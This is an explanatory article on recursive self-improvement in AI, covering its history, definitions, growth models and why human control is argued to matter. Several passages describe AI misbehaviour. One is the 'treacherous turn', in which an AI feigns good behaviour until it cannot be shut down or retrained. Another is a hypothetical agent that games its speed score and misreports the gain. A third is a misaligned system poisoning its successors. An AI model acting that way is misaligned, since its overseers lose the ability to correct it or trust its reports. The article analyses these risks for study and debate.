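# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how near it is and why human control is argued to be a condition for it going well

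## What recursive self-improvement and control mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same work better. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, but for decades no one could build such a system. Today the companies that make the leading AI systems use them for a growing share of their own research and programming. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

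If AI systems did most of the work behind AI progress, that progress might speed up greatly, and medical and scientific benefits might arrive years sooner. It might also become too fast for the people responsible for it to keep up. Discussions of recursive self-improvement therefore tend to turn to control, meaning people's actual ability to see what AI systems do, correct them and stop them.

### How a company builds a frontier model

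Researchers begin developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, by guessing which changes to the design, data or training method will help. They or their AI tools write the code, and they usually test each change on small models first, because a mistake there wastes little computing power.

Once the company has kept enough changes, it starts a long training run, called pre-training. It feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. Each time the network makes an error, the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

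Further training, called post-training, makes the raw model useful. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and in mathematics and programming an automatic check can reward the attempts that work. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, in which they test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, until they are satisfied with the results. They then add software, called scaffolding or a harness, that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. A model with this software is called an agent.

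All of this takes people's time and compute, both of which are scarce. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Choosing ideas, writing code and interpreting results have traditionally taken human time. Preparing data can take a lot of it too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as highly labour-intensive, though machine-generated data is reducing the labour. Pre-training mostly uses compute. Experiments need both, but at Anthropic, running one "now costs almost nothing in human time", although the company still has to pay for chips.

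Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for the research group Epoch AI and found that the long training runs behind released models took less than a quarter of each company's research compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, around a tenth of it on these final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and models that were never released. The sample is small, and the estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than computation, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, if the pattern is general, an AI system that takes over research eases the shortage of people right away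 but leaves the shortage of chips roughly where it was, because its experiments still need chips.

### Four things that share one name

The term "recursive self-improvement" is now widely used, but people don't agree on what it means. In June 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". The same month, Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet." The two companies may well agree about the facts but use the term differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They complain that the field's vocabulary of "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" lumps together very different ambitions, at least four of which are worth distinguishing.

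The mildest form is a system that revises its own output. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one. Nothing inside the model changes, so the gain disappears when the task ends. The survey recounts an influential finding that without outside feedback, such as a test that runs the code, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make a right answer wrong.

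A model can also train on data it generated. For example, it might attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and the developers then train it on the solutions that reach the correct answer. The gain lasts because training changes the model's weights, but it is limited by the quality of the signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count this as one form of recursive improvement in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. They think it plausible that today's models already help to make training data for the next ones.

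AI can also assist human researchers by writing code and running experiments, while people choose the problems and judge the results, so each round of improvement still involves a person. Anthropic treats this as a separate scenario, in which efficiency gains compound under human direction, and considers it the most likely path from here. OpenAI is aiming for more automation, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it states the aim of safely building "an automated AI researcher".

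The fourth is AI that designs its successor alone, and Anthropic reserves the term for this kind. People would mostly oversee and verify, and the pace would depend on the supply of compute and how efficiently the AI systems learn to use it. Even here the "self" is loose, because no AI has to rewrite itself while running. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which one AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Anthropic's definition requires only the easy kind.

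Chen, Wang and Qu sort their 1,250 papers along two lines. One is what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in use | An agent edits its own scaffolding | 393 |
| The model's weights, through training | A model learns from solutions it generated | 340 |
| The evaluator, which defines "better" | Developers train a model to grade answers | 318 |
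| AI research itself | Agents propose and run experiments | 139 |
| None directly: theory, limits and safety | A proof about when improvement must stop | 60 |

The other distinction is how much humans are still involved. A person may review every change, or the system may get its feedback automatically, for instance from a test suite, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements with no human review. This distinction separates an AI assistant from an AI that works alone, since both do research and differ only in who approves the results.

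Nearly all the papers fall in the middle position, where feedback is automatic and humans audit the work. The survey calls this bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed standard set from outside. Open-ended RSI would also change the standard or the mechanism of improvement, and the survey found very little of it. The survey acknowledges that it is incomplete, since companies publish only part of what they do, and the unpublished part is likely to be the most advanced. One person classified the papers, largely by keyword, so the counts are rough.

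*ReSI* (2026) uses a definition by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which improvement is recursive, rather than merely automatic, only if each new version is better at improving the versions after it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary research. AI can make training or chips' software more efficient without making the research process more productive, so a better product does not show that the system that made it has become better at making improvements.

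A clean way to check whether an improver has itself improved is to give the earlier and later versions the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test and looks for it in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Of these, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only four ran the swap test itself. Most of the studies have therefore not yet shown that their systems improve recursively, though a missing test does not refute a claim, and the audit covers only published papers, which leaves out most of what happens inside companies.

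### Software gains and hardware gains

Improvements to AI can come from software or hardware, and the two happen at very different speeds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines software broadly to include algorithms, code, data and the way a company organises its research. Hardware means more chips or better ones. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

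Suppose an AI company's system finds a way to run models on a third of the compute. The company can use the discovery almost at once to run three times as many copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next saving. If the system had instead designed a better chip, a factory would have to make it and someone would have to build the data centre, which typically takes years.

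The threefold figure is close to the recent rate of progress in training efficiency, which Genewein and colleagues estimate at about 3 times a year. They give a similar, conservative estimate for the fall in the cost of running models. Each year, hardware improvements have also given about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, and companies have raised their spending on compute about 2.5 times. The product of the three factors is roughly 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats more efficient software as equivalent to more chips. On these numbers, software efficiency has contributed more than either of the other two factors.

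Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. If it came from software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, it would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. This version gets most of the attention because its feedback loop is short. Some improvements take longer to feed back, however. Faster code spreads in a day, but an idea that only helps in a newly trained model has to wait for the training run, which the paper notes can last three months or more.

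### Alignment and control

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Control is people's ability to see what the system does, correct it and stop it, whatever aims it pursues. The two are easy to confuse because people seldom have reason to test their control over a system that behaves well.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to speed up the code that will train its next model. The agent has learned to maximize its speed score, and it reports a large gain that it achieved by skipping part of the calculation. However, it works on an isolated machine, an engineer checks each change against a slow, trusted run, and anyone on the team can halt it. The engineer finds the skipped calculation and rejects the change, so the company has control of the agent even though the agent is not aligned.

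Now suppose the agent always does exactly what the company would want. It makes thousands of changes a day, more than anyone has the time or skill to follow, in systems that nobody could switch off without wrecking months of work. This agent is aligned, but the company does not control it. Although things are going well, the company has no way to know that, and it could do nothing if the next version turned out differently.

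RSI makes the distinction matter more because each system helps build the next. An aligned system might build a less aligned successor by mistake. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned one could "poison" the development of its successors, while people who no longer do the research lose the expertise they would need to notice. Humans therefore have to be able to control the whole chain of successors as well as the current system. In the extreme failure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

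In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use "control" to mean the joint capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt AI systems. They treat control and capability as separate quantities that can grow at different rates. They acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit. A widening gap between the two would not prove that control had become inadequate, because the safeguards might have been more than sufficient to begin with.

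### The argument in four claims

The case for worrying about RSI now, and for insisting on human control, comes down to four claims:

1. AI systems can automate AI research and engineering, in large part or in full.
2. That automation can accelerate AI progress, because each generation speeds up the making of the next.
3. This may happen soon, within years.
4. It will go well only if humans keep control throughout.

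People often accept or reject these four claims together, but it is possible to accept some and not others. The second claim is conditional, so someone who doubts that AI will ever choose research problems well can still agree that full automation would speed up research. Someone else may accept the first claim but reject the second because they think the remaining slow steps will limit overall speed. Anthropic reports a small example of this, in which AI systems wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues, who take all four claims seriously, call the evidence for acceleration preliminary and mixed. The third claim is about dates, so someone who doesn't expect any of this until 2060 can still accept the other three.

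The fourth claim is the most independent of the others. A measurement showing that agents run experiments faster than people supports the first claim but has no bearing on whether people must stay in charge. Someone could also accept the first three claims and reject the fourth, trusting alignment alone to make the outcome good. Anthropic's essay allows for such a future, in which the models prove aligned and capable enough to find safety solutions that people have not, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find them.

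## 1951–2014: The first arguments for an intelligence explosion

In 1951, when only a handful of computers existed, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, gave a lecture on machines overtaking people. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). He expected this because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, not because they would design other machines.

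In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but said that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He also answered a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Drawing on the surviving text, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) gives Turing's reply that a working machine does follow its orders, but the people who give them need not know what the consequences will be.

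### Good's argument and its proviso

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added a feedback loop to the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He supposed that someone had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and then had it design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the explosion could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

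He also worried that people might have too little time to adapt to intelligent machines. He suspected that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was close to some critical size, and that the world would then go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition.

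Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined the route in more detail. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would cost little extra. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under the control of the United Nations, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

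The version of the argument that people quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would also be better designers and could repeat the process. Good left this repetition implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but it is what causes the explosion. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

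The proviso is strange because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. The machine has to be cooperative before anyone has worked out how to control it, so control here depends on something close to alignment. Later writers often left the proviso out. Yudkowsky's 2013 quotation of the passage ends with a full stop just before it, and Ord's ends a sentence earlier. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge challenged the assumption behind the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

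Good was in favour of building the machine, and he opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, he suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he did expect the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment.

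The argument includes no quantities. "Even better machines" could mean twice as good or 1% better, and the next design might take a week or a decade. Most of the work that followed was an attempt to supply these quantities.

### Seed AI and the returns on reinvestment

Good started from a machine that already outperforms every person at every intellectual task. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more modest starting point, which he called a "seed AI". A seed AI has to understand its own design well enough to improve it, and then use each improvement to find the next, but it need not match people at everything else. Turing had proposed in 1950 to build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it, but that machine would learn within a design that people chose, while a seed AI would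 also change its design.

Whether such a process takes off depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one successor, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

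The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction grows, and the delay strongly affects how fast. Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium does not try to get around its control rods and an AI system might. But the delay matters for AI too, because software gains feed back much sooner than hardware gains.

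He sketched three possible worlds. In the first, each further step in ability needs exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement fizzles out. In the second, AI research behaves like the world economy, reinvesting its gains and growing steadily, but faster than before. In the third, the returns on self-improvement are well above one and arrive quickly, so the first system to get there pulls far ahead of everyone else.

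Yudkowsky thought the third likely, and one of his arguments came from a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, engineers running on those computers would take 18 months for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe the literal result, but he argued that faster researchers should push progress above the old trend unless chips became harder to improve at just the rate the engineers sped up, which is roughly what Kurzweil had suggested.

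Ord has since pointed out that the infinite result depends on the time per round shrinking towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed time, such as the length of a training run, progress might still be extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvement in each round.

The historical evidence that Yudkowsky collected was mixed. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202, against about 2,700 for IBM's Deep Blue, with about a fifth of the computing speed, so better software had more than made up for weaker hardware. On the other hand, the number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, yet it was very doubtful that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He argued against picking a favourite curve from such a list, because all the cases are true at once and a good model would have to explain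 them together. He did not have such a model, and he presented the paper as an open problem.

### One project or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a debate the two held in 2008 on the blog they shared. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. In earlier work, he had projected that the world economy would double every month to a year. But he doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind.

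His best reason was that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which people find in different places and then copy, sell or leak to each other. To benefit from everyone else's discoveries, a project has to trade with others, which gives away part of its lead. Farming and industry each raised the growth rate many times over without one small group ending up with everything.

Yudkowsky's best reply was that no earlier boom had improved the brains doing the inventing. Farmers and factory owners could reinvest their profits in land or machines but not in better brains, whereas an AI project could reinvest in making its AI smarter. He thought the gains from greater intelligence might be very large, since humans have only about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, yet trade has not allowed chimpanzees to keep up with us.

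Hanson's evidence comes from real economies, though none of them had researchers who could be upgraded. Yudkowsky's mechanism is plausible but has no track record. Which of them is right depends on how much of a leading project's progress comes from its own AI systems. If most of it does, the project's lead compounds, but if the project relies on published papers, suppliers and staff who change employers, its rivals improve nearly as fast. The difference matters for control because a broad takeoff involves many parties and gives people some time to react, while in a local one nearly everything depends on a single system's goals. AI development since 2008 has looked more like Hanson's picture, because several companies have stayed close together at the front. However, people did most of the research in those years, so this doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction.

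### Chalmers's weakest premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument so that critics could say exactly which part they rejected. In his notation, AI is a machine of at least human level, AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

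1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there would be AI++. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument without expecting a sudden change.

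He defended the second premise by noting that people would probably make AI by a method they could extend, such as programming or machine learning. Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but doing more of it does not create anything smarter.

The third premise is the weakest. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers called this "the key issue" in a later reply to his critics, which Yudkowsky quotes. Suppose a system at level 100 can design one at 110. If that one can design one at 120, and so on, the chain has no limit. But if each gain is half the one before, the levels run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said.

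Intelligence may also not be a single quantity. Chalmers allowed for this, and said the argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself, provided other abilities rise with it. A system could still keep getting better at designing AI while getting little better at anything else.

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped the process, it would more likely be a lack of will than a lack of ability. He also proposed developing the first such systems inside a simulated world with no connection to ours. But he recognized that anything useful people learned by watching the system would also give it a way to influence them.

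### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom put the question of speed into one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes.

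Suppose that a system stands at level 100, with 100 units of effort going into it and a recalcitrance of 10. It gains 10 points a month. What happens by the time it reaches 200 depends on who does the research and on how recalcitrance behaves:

| Who does the research | Recalcitrance | Monthly gain at level 100 | Monthly gain at level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with constant effort | Stays at 10 | 10 | 10 |
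| The AI, with effort equal to its level | Stays at 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The AI, with effort equal to its level | Doubles to 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The AI, with effort equal to its level | Quadruples to 40 | 10 | 5 |

If effort rises and recalcitrance stays constant, the system improves by 10% a month and doubles about every seven months. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, automating the research gains nothing over the human team, and if it rises faster, progress slows even though the researcher keeps getting better. The doublings would come faster and faster only if recalcitrance fell or effort grew faster than the system's level, for example because efficiency gains also let the company run more copies.

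Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He expected effort to jump at what he called the crossover, when the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, might be low at about the same time. A system that has just learned to read well can take in whole libraries, and if software was what had held AI back, a lot of computing power may already be available.

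These reasons were not based on measurements, and the formula adds no evidence for them. In 2014, researchers could measure recalcitrance only by observing how fast effort turned into progress, so the equation was more a way to describe progress than a law that could predict it. Researchers later tried to estimate effort and recalcitrance from data on software and chips.

Bostrom wanted people to solve the control problem before the takeoff, because a takeoff lasting hours or days would leave no time to deliberate, let alone do research or pass a law. The only safeguards would be those already in place when it began.

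Bostrom also thought that testing a weak system would not show how a strong one behaves. A system might have aims its developers would not approve of and be clever enough to know it. Its best plan would then be to behave well only until they could no longer switch it off or retrain it. Bostrom called this change in behavior the treacherous turn. An aligned system and a scheming one would both pass the test, so passing is poor evidence that a system is aligned.

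The story holds only if the system becomes good at concealment before it makes a clumsy attempt that someone notices, and if people can judge it only by its behaviour. If they could read its plans from its internal workings, they would not have to rely on a clean record alone.

### Trusting a successor

In 1965 Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought the machine could easily avoid this by gradually improving itself with new equipment instead. But a machine that has a goal might have a better reason to refuse, because it may have no way to be sure that its successor will share that goal. Gradual improvement doesn't remove this problem, since many small changes can add up to a different machine.

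A designer can't check everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor before approving it. Yudkowsky observed that Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves. To predict every move, they would have had to be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits the use of mathematical proof to keep self-improving AI safe. Suppose that an AI system acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it builds a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the first system must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic can't prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. The first system can therefore approve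 a successor that reasons by weaker rules than its own, but not one that reasons by the same rules. The same limit applies to each successor, so the rules get weaker with every generation.

Logicians have found partial ways round this, and today's AI systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems. Their developers rely on tests, which give probabilities rather than proofs. That avoids Löb's theorem, but small risks add up over a long chain of successors. If each generation had an independent 99% chance of passing on the right aims, the chance of those aims surviving a hundred generations would be about 37%. People overseeing the chain face the same problem as a machine judging its successor, but the gap between them and the system they are judging grows with each generation.

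### Early objections

Some of the first objections questioned whether human-level machines were worth building. In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if you could build such a machine, you could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

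An editor of the volume raised a more serious objection in a note at the end of Good's 1962 article. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, and that human scientists might get useful clues from experiences that nobody can put into machine language.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, developed both points in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a body and an environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, tools and several thousand years of accumulated knowledge, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much more.

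Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that brains are fitted to their surroundings, but argued that the fit can't be very tight, since human brains evolved on the savannah and have taken people to the Moon. He also argued that civilization doesn't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a physicist. Chollet's point about accumulated knowledge has lost some of its force because AI companies now train their models on an enormous share of what people have written. The point still has some force when the knowledge has to come from new experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

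Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, because it produces better instruments, computers and methods that scientists use to do more science. Yet the effort going into science has grown exponentially while, in his view, the rate of important discoveries has stayed about the same. Each field gets harder as people solve the easier problems, and as their numbers grow, researchers spend more time coordinating and keeping up with the literature. He expected self-improving AI to face the same difficulties.

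Yudkowsky had already granted most of the facts in 2013, and called himself "a true cynic" about the returns to extra scientists. But he pointed out that all of that science was done by human brains that stayed essentially the same throughout. He suspected that social factors diluted the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrived, though he also offered a less cynical explanation, that later science is harder. The difference matters for AI because systems that can copy what they know directly to each other might escape much of the social friction. They would still face harder problems, but with far more labour to apply to them, and the outcome would depend on whether the difficulty or the labour grew faster.

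## 2014–2025: A growth model of AI research that speeds itself up

Economists had already measured how research effort and rising difficulty affect progress in ordinary industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced across various industries, products and firms. In every case, effort was rising steeply while each researcher achieved less. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

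Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much progress those researchers produced. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times in four decades. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of researchers went with nearly five doublings of density.

The US economy as a whole did much worse. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that from 1948 to 2014 research inputs grew by 5.15% a year. Productivity, meaning the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.41% a year. Each doubling of research effort went with about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

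Ideas got harder to find both in chips and in the economy at large, but much faster in the latter. Economists use the term "returns to research effort", or r, for the number of times output doubles when effort doubles.

### The growth equation

The usual model of AI research adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it as:

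dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is the effective amount of research labour, which depends on both the number of researchers and how good they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger team helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

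Growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve. Like Bostrom's formula, the equation divides effort by difficulty, but researchers can try to estimate its exponents.

As long as people do the research, a company can keep the growth rate steady only by hiring. When A doubles, the denominator rises by a factor of 2^β. The numerator must rise by the same factor, which takes β/λ doublings of E. Each doubling of E therefore supports λ/β doublings of A, so r = λ/β.

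Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Better software lets the company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation leaves only one variable:

Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement in the software raises the growth rate. If λ and β are equal, the software improves at a steady rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

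Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the same condition without algebra in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce has doubled.

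### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues use this model to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

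Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then λ − β is −0.2, so each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer.

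| Doubling of software quality | Months if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months if λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

After 17 months, software in the first case is about 500 times better than at the start. In the second it is about nine times better, not far below the 14 times that steady doubling every 4.5 months would give. So progress continues even when r is below 1, and for the first year or so it might be hard to distinguish from steady doubling.

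Both cases start from today's pace, but automation would probably raise it at once, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time of AI software at around six months, and guess that it might fall to a month or two. Even with an r of 0.7, a starting doubling time of one month would give about a 30-fold improvement in ten months. They think this is perhaps similar to how fast the most capable AI systems improve now, with hardware, software and spending all growing, but it would happen when AI could already do all of the research.

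The 17-month figure is also fragile because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while their ratio, r, determines only whether progress accelerates at all. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. Its r of 1.25 is not much lower than the 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but the difference is only 0.08, so each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last. Starting from the same 4.5 months, the pace of progress would take more than six years to rise tenfold.

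Historical data can't easily settle which pair of exponents is right. When effort and output both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of the exponents but learn almost nothing about either one separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, 67 years of US economic data provide about as much information as three independent observations. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

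### Estimates of r for software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength and record the tests they run on proposed changes. Using the number of tests as a measure of research effort, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their summary of the work, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, calls this weak evidence against runaway growth, because the estimate is just below the threshold but does not rule out a value above it.

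For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, along with the number of different authors publishing in the field. They started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on that single data point. All four central estimates came out above 1, but none of them excluded a value below 1 at the usual standard of statistical significance. The table includes the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the US economy for comparison:

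| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson based their estimate on these figures. They gave the most weight to image recognition, the closest of the fields to today's leading AI systems, where the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4. They argued that the true r for AI as a whole was higher. Improvements in post-training and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training methods, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of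 chips. They concluded that a software-driven intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" after full automation.

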